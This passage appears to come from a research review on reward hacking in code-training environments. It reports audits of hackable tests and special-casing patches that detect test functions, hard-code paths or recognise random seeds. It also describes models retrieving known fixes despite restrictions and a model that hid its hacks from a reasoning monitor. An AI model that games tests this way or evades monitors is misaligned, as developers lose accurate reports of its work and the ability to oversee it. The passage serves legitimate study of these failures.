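These results are consistent with those from deliberately hackable tests. When tests overlook a case in one task, they reward a mistake that may be useless in other tasks, whereas the early exit or editing the test file can work across many tasks. The danger to training seems to depend more on whether the model can find one method that keeps working than on how many wrong programs the tests accept.

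### How often real training tests accept wrong code

Audits of public training tasks show that gaps in the tests are common, although the figures depend heavily on the audit method. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, asked a Claude model to write patches that would pass a task's tests without fixing the bug. A task counted as hackable if a patch passed its tests but behaved differently from the developers' fix on at least one input.

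Claude Sonnet 4 found such patches for 11 of 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks, or 22 per cent. An earlier version of the audit, which Zhang quotes, gave 25 to 28.5 per cent over two sets of tasks. The figure fell partly because a check for mistaken hacks found three tasks where the only "hack" that passed was the correct fix. On R2E-Gym, a collection built for training, between two and four of 16 usable tasks were hackable.

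Some of the patches are clear special-casing. One changed the program's behaviour only when it detected that a particular test function was running. Another applied the right settings only to the file names that appeared in the test. Other patches in the count are less clearly wrong, because they may differ from the developers' fix only on inputs that are not in the bug report. Counting only differences on inputs in the bug report lowers the rate for Sonnet 4 from 22 to 8 per cent.

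With the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the attacker, the rate on the same tasks rose to 58 per cent, or 22 per cent by the stricter count. This is direct evidence that a more capable model can find hacks that a weaker one misses. A developer who checks training tasks with an older model may therefore underestimate how easily the next model can hack them, as Anthropic found with its computer-use tasks. But Rajan told both models to look for hacks, so the comparison measures their ability to find hacks, not their inclination to look for them.

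The more important question for training is how often models without such instructions earn rewards for wrong code. These figures come from attempts that passed their tests:

| Source of the attempts | Number checked | Judged wrong |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-smith, used to fine-tune a public coding agent | 873 | 6.9% |
| R2E-Gym, used to fine-tune another | 485 | 5.4% |
| Open-SWE-Traces, from Nvidia | 384 | 2.3% |
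| SWE-Gym, patches by Qwen3.5-9B | 1,854 | 26.1% |

The first three rows are from Rajan and the last is from Zhang and colleagues. The SWE-Gym rate is much higher partly because the two audits used different standards. Zhang and colleagues counted a patch as wrong if two language models rejected it and a test exposed a fault, even if the fault occurred on an input that the bug report didn't mention. On SWE-smith, 19.4 per cent of the attempts differed from the correct fix on a case in the bug report, but a language model then judged most of those differences harmless or unclear, and no person reviewed them.

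Rajan found clear examples of special-casing in the SWE-smith data. One patch made an exception for the exact path that the test checked. Another recognised the test's random-number seeds and returned answers from a table. Both passed their tests, and the developers then fine-tuned a model on a collection that included such attempts. Khalifa and colleagues found that cheats can lead to hacking in later reinforcement learning even when they make up only about 1 per cent of such a collection. It is unclear whether the public agent learned anything similar, because only some of the 6.9 per cent are special cases and nobody has compared the agent with a copy trained on cleaned data.

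Tests can also reject correct code. Zhang and colleagues found this problem in 55 per cent of 2,001 SWE-Gym tasks. Some tests required an exact error message or internal function name that was not in the bug report. In a sample of the original tasks, 74 per cent of those that Qwen3.5-9B never solved had such a test, compared with 20 per cent of those it sometimes solved. When the team added a sentence stating the missing requirement to one task, passes rose from zero to seven out of eight attempts.

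A task whose tests reject every reasonable fix is nearly impossible for an honest model. In SWE-Gym, such tasks mostly waste effort, because the tests are hidden and all attempts fail. But if a model could read or edit the tests, a hack might be the only attempt that passes, and group-relative training strongly reinforces a single passing attempt. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tends to special-case tests after repeated honest attempts fail, as one would expect if it had trained on tasks like these. Anthropic later rewrote instructions that didn't match what its tests rewarded, which suggests it had found this problem in its own training.

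Repairing tests to block hacks can also make them reject correct solutions. When Rajan had a language model write new tests to block known hacks, 62 per cent of them also rejected the developers' correct fix. A careless repair may therefore block one hack but leave the model with no legitimate way to pass.

### Hacking in Qwen's own training

*The Verification Horizon* describes the Qwen Team's review of attempts on its reinforcement learning tasks. The most common suspect behaviour was overfitting to visible tests, the category closest to special-casing, which an automated reviewer identified in 30 per cent of attempts. This category can include anything from a hard-coded answer to a narrow but genuine fix. These attempts passed 52 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for all attempts, so overfitting had no obvious advantage, though it may have helped if models overfit mostly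 on difficult tasks.

The team then changed the reward. In one training run, a program watched each attempt for signs that the model was looking up an existing solution, such as a visit to the page with the original fix. Attempts that matched a known pattern lost part of their reward. The team reviewed new attempts at regular intervals and added any new shortcuts to the list. Another run had no such penalty. The table compares the two on three benchmarks:

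| Benchmark | Penalty for shortcuts | Passed without a detected shortcut | Passed with a detected shortcut | All passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | No | 36.5% | 41.4% | 77.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Yes | 65.0% | 0.7% | 65.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | No | 50.7% | 23.8% | 74.5% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Yes | 66.3% | 0.8% | 67.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro | No | 33.4% | 20.6% | 54.0% |
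| SWE-bench Pro | Yes | 50.3% | 0.1% | 50.4% |

Without the penalty, the model passed more tests on every benchmark but passed them honestly much less often. On SWE-bench Verified, more than half of its passes involved a detected shortcut. With the penalty, nearly all of those shortcuts disappeared and many more tasks had a clean solution, so the model could evidently solve many of the tasks whose solutions it had been looking up. The change in the reward had a large effect, on a much stronger model than those in most academic experiments.

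The same program supplied the penalty and counted the shortcuts, so the model could have moved to methods that the program didn't recognise. Baker and colleagues found a similar problem when they penalised a model for hacks that a monitor detected in its reasoning. The model improved at first, but with more training it continued to hack and stopped mentioning the hacks in its reasoning. Qwen's regular updates to the list reduce this risk but don't remove it. Qwen's experiment concerns searches for existing fixes, and the team doesn't report whether the penalty changed the rate of special-casing.

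The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar change in a model with 80 billion parameters. The team had removed the record of later changes from each training project, because it could contain the fix. Late in training, the model began to retrieve the fix from the public copy of the project. The team then blocked commands that included both the project's address and a tool for downloading it, and told the model when it had tried something forbidden. Manual checks suggested that this effectively ended the hacking.

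The report attributes the new methods to the model's growing capability. That is plausible, because the average attempt grew from 50 to 130 turns over the same training, which gave the model more chances to look for a way around a restriction. But retrieved fixes also earned the full reward until the team blocked them, so in this run, as in OpenAI's large one, the effects of capability and reward can't be separated.

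### Model size and reward

None of these experiments varies both model size and the reward. Some of them give conflicting hints about what would happen if both changed.

*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy* includes two Alibaba models from the same family. The one with 7 billion parameters learned the early exit later than the larger models learned their preferred tricks, and used it less. This fits the capability explanation, but Meta's 8-billion-parameter model hacked readily, so size alone doesn't determine how quickly a model learns to hack.

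In work on programs for graphics chips, by contrast, Woo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) cite an earlier report in *TritonRL* that hacking was particularly common in models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. The model has to write a fast, specialised routine, and the usual shortcut is to call an existing library function that gives the right answer. Weak models may take this shortcut more often because they can't write the routine.

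Woo and colleagues also compared two specialised models with the general models they were built from. On 100 tasks, both specialised models produced more programs that avoided the real work. AutoTriton had been trained by reinforcement learning with test-based rewards, so the training-signal explanation would predict its increase. But KernelLLM had only learned from examples, which suggests that careless fine-tuning can make shortcuts more common even without a reward for passing tests. Woo and colleagues then trained their own 8-billion-parameter model with checks that gave no reward to programs that avoided the work, and it produced far fewer of them.

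A decisive experiment would train two copies each of a small and a large model from the same family, one with sound tests and the other with exploitable ones. All four copies would then attempt the same impossible tasks. If capability is enough, the large model should hack more than the small one even after training with sound tests. If the reward is the main cause, both models should hack much more after training with exploitable tests. If the large model hacks often only after training with exploitable tests, and the small one rarely hacks in either case, then hacking requires both the reward and the ability to find exploits for it to reinforce. The experiment would need several runs of each kind, because hacking can start early in one run and never appear in the next.
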